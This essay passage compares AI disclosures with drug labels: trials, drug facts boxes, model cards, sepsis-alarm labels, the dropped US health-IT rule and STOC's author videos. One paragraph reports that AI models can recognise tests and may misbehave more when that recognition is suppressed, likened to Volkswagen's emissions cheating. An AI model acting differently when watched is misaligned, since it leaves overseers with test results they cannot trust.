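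Further training can also restore a subject that was left out of a model's training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute and other bodies, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict the properties of proteins. They compared models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, and just as much on other proteins. This supports Rathi and Radford's finding in a very different kind of model. But further training on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost ability, with about 80 dollars' worth of computing for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it would be higher for a much larger model, and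 the method requires access to the missing data.

A model may be able to answer questions on a subject left out of its training if it is given something to read. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage that contained the answer, their filtered models did well on the biology questions, as the unfiltered model did. A chatbot with a search tool can find such passages itself. A statement that a cookie contains no peanuts can be relied on until the cookie is eaten, but a statement that a model had no medical training could mislead a patient once a clinic connected the model to a medical library, even though the statement would still be true.

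## Labels based on tested effects

To know how safely the clinic's chatbot answers medical questions, a patient needs results from tests of that chatbot with the library connected. Drug labels give this kind of result because companies must test a drug on patients before selling it.

### From trial to label

A company usually tests a new drug on people in three stages. First, a few dozen volunteers take it so researchers can see how the body handles it and which doses people tolerate. Then perhaps a few hundred patients with the disease try different doses. In the last stage, researchers randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, often a placebo. FDA reviewers examine the data, and when they approve the drug, they also approve the wording of its label.

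| Part of the label | What it tells a doctor | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Indications | Which condition the drug treats, and in whom | Trials that showed a benefit in those patients |
| Dosage | How much to give, and how often | Trials that compared doses |
| Adverse reactions | How often side effects occurred with the drug and with the dummy pill | Counts from the trials |
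| Warnings | Serious dangers, and patients at special risk | Trials, and reports after the drug goes on sale |

Each statement applies to the kind of patient who took part in the trials. If a company tested its drug only on adults under 65, it can't promise on the label that the drug works the same way in children or frail 85-year-olds. Doctors may still prescribe it to them, which is called *off-label* use, but the company may not advertise it for that purpose.

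Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If an effect occurs in a share *r* of patients and the trial has *n* patients, the chance of seeing at least one case is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A trial in which 3,000 patients take the drug has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000, but only a 26 per cent chance if the side effect affects 1 in 10,000.

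The FDA therefore keeps collecting evidence after the drug reaches the market. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects, and companies must pass on the reports they receive. These reports cannot show how common an effect is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported, and some patients would have fallen ill anyway. But they can reveal dangers that the trials were too small to detect. For the most serious dangers, the FDA can require a *boxed warning*, which appears inside a black border at the top of the label.

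Since approving the sleeping pill zolpidem, sold as Ambien, in 1992, the FDA has changed the recommended dose and the warnings on its label, although the drug itself has stayed the same. In 2013 the agency halved the recommended dose for women, from 10 milligrams to 5, because about 15 per cent of women, compared with 3 per cent of men, still had enough of the drug in their blood after eight hours to make driving dangerous. In 2019 it added a boxed warning to zolpidem and two similar drugs after finding 66 cases over 26 years in which people were seriously harmed while sleepwalking, driving or doing something else when not fully awake. Twenty of those people died.

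### The drug facts box

Some of what the FDA's reviewers learn never reaches the label. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, doctors at Dartmouth Medical School, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that reviewers spend as much as a year on the trial data, yet "in many cases, information gets lost between FDA review and the approved label" (Dartmouth Medical School, 2009). In the largest trial of one of their examples, the sleeping pill Lunesta, patients on the drug fell asleep 15 minutes faster and slept 37 minutes longer, on average, than those on a dummy pill. The label stated only that the drug worked better than the dummy pill.

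Schwartz and Woloshin had already designed a remedy, the *drug facts box*, which gives the share of patients who had each good or bad outcome in a trial, with the drug and without it. *Dartmouth Medicine* magazine describes an early test they ran with their colleague H. Gilbert Welch. They took real advertisements for Vioxx, Pravachol and Plavix, changed the names, and added a box of benefit figures to one version of each. Readers thought the drugs were much less effective when they saw the figures.

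In 2009 the three doctors published two randomised trials of the full box. They gave some people advertisements with the box and others the same advertisements with the usual small print, known as the brief summary. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* reports that 231 adults aged 35 to 70 compared two heartburn drugs, and another 219 read about two drugs that prevent heart disease.

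| What participants did | With the box | With the small print |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that one heartburn drug worked much better than the other | 70% | 8% |
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug cut the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

Among people who saw the small print, 65 per cent overestimated the cholesterol drug's benefit at least tenfold, according to Dartmouth Medicine. Advertisements encourage this mistake by quoting relative figures. If a drug cuts heart attacks from 2 patients in 100 to 1 in 100, its maker can truthfully advertise a 50 per cent reduction, although 99 of every 100 patients gain nothing. In WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*, Woloshin compares this to a half-price sale, which saves a lot on a television but only a few cents on gum.

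These effects are far larger than the 11 calories that menu labels take off a meal, but the drug trials tested what people understood and which drug they said they would take, not what they later took. The trials also covered only four advertisements. Still, they are good evidence that ordinary readers can use clearly presented test results.

The box needs its second column because a figure of 2 heart attacks per 100 patients means little unless the reader knows how often similar people who didn't take the drug had heart attacks. A label for the French newspaper's chatbot would need a comparison too. If the chatbot changes the meaning of 2 quotations in 100, the editor can't judge that figure without knowing how often a human interpreter working to the same deadline does the same.

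### Model cards and system cards

The *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the closest thing AI developers have to an effect statement. It lists a model's intended uses, other uses its developers can foresee, and its test results, broken down by factors such as the group of people affected. A *system card* covers the whole product, which may combine several models with filters and other software. OpenAI argued in comments to the US government that these documents should cover the system, because its effects depend partly on how people use it and on safeguards outside the model.

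*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found that developers filled in such documents very unevenly. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the training data like ingredients, with the share from each source, such as 67 per cent from a filtered collection of web pages and 4.5 per cent from Wikipedia. For Llama 2, Meta reported only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and how the company had built its dataset. Readers could not tell whether a gap in a document reflected the system or a decision to withhold information.

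The developers of leading models now publish many more test results than they used to, and some pay outsiders to run tests. The results are often more informative than a training data summary, because training data do not fully determine how a model will behave. But the company usually chooses the tests and writes the system card that reports them. Drug companies also run their own trials, but FDA staff can examine the data and reject the label wording a company proposes, whereas no agency has that power over system cards.

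The cards have also grown long. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 ran to 120 pages and, like the drug labels that list 70 side effects, was hard to use for a single decision. For example, an editor couldn't learn from it how often the model mistranslates Arabic interviews.

### A label for a sepsis alarm

Hospitals have come closer to a true drug label for AI. In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University published a one-page "Model Facts" label for software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its headings follow those of a drug label, including uses, directions and warnings. According to the label, the software estimates the chance that an adult patient will develop sepsis within four hours. The warnings include not using it in intensive care without further evaluation, because Duke had not tested it there.

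A warning of that kind matters because software that works in one hospital can fail in another. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis alarm by Epic, a large maker of hospital records software, on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The alarm missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, or 67 per cent. It went off in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those, about 12 per cent, involved patients with sepsis. On a common scale of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

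A label can also show that a tool measures the wrong thing. The California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2019 study of a program that American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less and the program underestimated how ill they were. A hospital official who saw "predicts: cost of care" on a label would at least have had a reason to ask whether cost was a good measure of need.

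### The federal rule and its removal

The US government made such details compulsory for part of the market. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies medical records software, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Under a rule published in January 2024, certified software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool from January 2025. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who had paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, how the developer had tested it and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The rule set no minimum accuracy, so a poor tool could comply if its developer described it honestly.

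In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the cards. It published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and the rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The 31 facts therefore remain compulsory for about three more weeks. Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the change ends the duties to display the facts and keep them up to date, as well as the risk management requirement. The $1.55 billion saving in the title comes from the whole rule, which also removes 14 other certification requirements and revises several more.

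ONC argued mainly that almost nobody used the cards. The agency wrote that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them, and that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. It also argued that technology companies outside the certification programme did not have to provide them, and that removing the cards would encourage innovation.

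ONC's argument that evidence is lacking is weak, because the cards had been compulsory for less than a year when ONC made that argument, and hospitals have no reason to publish how often their staff open a screen. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed it. Some said the real readers were the hospital teams who buy software and check its safety, not doctors on shift. That would resemble the system for medicines, where pharmacists and FDA reviewers read trial data that patients never see.

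California's evidence for the cards has gaps too. The state's Justice Department began asking hospitals about their software in 2022. Many said they relied on the seller's word that a tool was fair and could learn little about how it worked. These replies show that hospitals needed the information, but most predate the cards and so cannot show that the cards met the need. The department also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals and technology companies, in which about 90 per cent of roughly 150 respondents called transparency important. People who join such a group are more interested in the subject than most hospital managers. The department argued more convincingly that if the cards are hard to use, that is a reason to improve them.

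Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital with one supplier may have to accept whatever it is offered. The agency considers safety a matter for the FDA, but many predictive tools built into medical records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

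### Front-of-package labels for devices

*A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices* (Gerke, 2025) proposes labels for tools that the FDA does review. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, but it has no labelling standards written for them, and users often cannot find out what data a device was trained on. Gerke, a law professor, wants the FDA to require two labels modelled on food labels. An "AI Facts" label would give the details, like a Nutrition Facts panel, and a simple label on the front would give the main message at a glance. An app would build on the front label.

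Chile's black octagon warnings on food support using a simple front label, since warnings change what people choose more than tables of numbers do. An octagon needs a threshold, which regulators could set for sugar because a gram of sugar is the same in any shop, but a medical tool's performance can vary between hospitals. The Epic sepsis alarm performed far worse in Michigan than its maker had reported, so a single grade on the front of a sepsis tool could mislead hospitals that bought it. The label would have to name the patients on whom the developer tested the tool, or be updated when a hospital ran its own test.

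### A molecule and a chatbot

A drug label suits the sepsis alarm and a sleeping pill because each has one purpose. A general chatbot fits the model less well, because people use it for everything from translation to legal advice, and no company could run a trial of each use. The newspaper could run a trial of its own use, though. Suppose it takes 300 Arabic quotations that professional interpreters translated for old stories, has the chatbot translate them, and finds that 6 of the chatbot's translations change the meaning. The error rate is 2 per cent, and since 300 is a small sample, the true rate probably lies between 1 and 4 per cent. That result would hold only for Arabic news interviews translated into French. Using the chatbot for contracts would be off-label, and the newspaper would be responsible for that use.

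A bigger problem is that a developer may replace a chatbot several times a year and keep its name, whereas ibuprofen is the same molecule it was in the 1960s. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 84 per cent of the time and the June version 51 per cent, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to work step by step. A label would need to carry a version number and expire when that version is replaced.

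A new version of an AI system is faster to test than a new drug. The newspaper can run its 300 quotations through a new version in an afternoon, while a new drug trial takes years. The FDA already allows a similar kind of retesting for medical device software. A company can submit a plan that describes which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

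Unlike a pill, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, so its test results may not show how it behaves in real use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave leading models 1,000 records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use. The best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. This doesn't show that models behave differently when they recognise a test, but Anthropic reported that year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some tests when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising them. Similarly, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleanly when the software detected an emissions test, and the official figures were wrong for years.

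Drug researchers don't tell patients whether they are taking the real drug or a placebo, and AI testers can similarly try to make a test look like ordinary work. Testers can also examine what an AI system does after release, when it cannot easily recognize that it is being tested.

In a pilot in six states this year, for example, companies used AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare, the US health programme for older people, should pay for certain treatments. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit showed that in Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests. Human reviewers then raised the total to 84 per cent, approving 58 per cent of the requests that the AI had not (22 ÷ 38). Some of these may have been doubtful cases that the AI was right to pass on, so the figure is not an error rate. But a hospital or a patient could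 learn more from it than from a test that the company ran before the launch. The records became public only because of the lawsuit. NTIA suggested that the government could make AI disclosures easier to access, as the FDA does with its database of side effect reports.

### Someone who answers for the article

An effect statement helps the newspaper's editor more than its readers. If the chatbot changes the meaning of 2 per cent of quotations and the flood article contains six translated ones, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 11 per cent (1 − 0.98⁶). The editor can have an Arabic speaker check all six. If the checker catches nine errors in ten, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. A reader who sees "2 per cent" under the article can't tell whether anyone checked the quotations or which one to doubt, because the figure is an average across the chatbot's work.

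Drug regulators don't rely on the label alone. In the European Union, a company must employ a Qualified Person, a trained specialist who certifies each batch of medicine before it can be sold. An article could similarly name a person who checked it and can defend it.

STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a strict version of this idea for its 2027 meeting. The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, and authors no longer need to understand a problem to write a paper solving it. Authors who don't understand the problem would probably be unable to explain their result or answer questions about it at the conference.

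STOC still requires a contribution statement for substantial AI use, though not for polishing. Every listed author must be human and responsible for the paper. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may be an author on more than five. Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* lets authors use AI to prepare slides or edit the recording, but an author has to give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

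The video gives reviewers some evidence of whether the authors can explain their claims, which a list of the tasks AI did cannot show. The rule also means reviewers don't need to detect how much AI wrote. An author who used AI for nearly everything and then worked hard to understand the result can pass.

The video rule has weaknesses. An author can rehearse a script that a chatbot wrote, and a recording can't answer a follow-up question. The videos stay private, and reviewers don't have to watch them. Someone can also explain a false proof fluently, so a good talk is evidence that the speaker understands the proof, but not that the proof is correct. Videos were due on 16 November and the conference will announce its decisions in February, so nobody yet knows whether the talks have affected any decisions.

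The videos also take a lot of time. STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers, roughly twice the usual number. At 25 minutes each, the videos would total about 694 hours, or a manageable 7 hours for each of the 99 committee members. ICLR, the machine learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, and videos of the same length would total 25,000 hours. FOCS, another theory conference, holds authors accountable for everything in their papers, including errors and invented references that AI produced, but does not require them to show that they understand it.

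A newspaper couldn't film an explanation of every story, and its readers wouldn't watch, but it could print a line under the flood article, such as "Claire Martin checked the translated quotations against the recordings", with an address for complaints. Readers can't verify that line any more than they can verify an "AI" icon. But if a witness complains of being misquoted, Martin has to produce the recordings, which gives her a reason to listen carefully. The line does little good if the newspaper gives her forty articles a day to check, because she would take the blame for errors she had no time to find.
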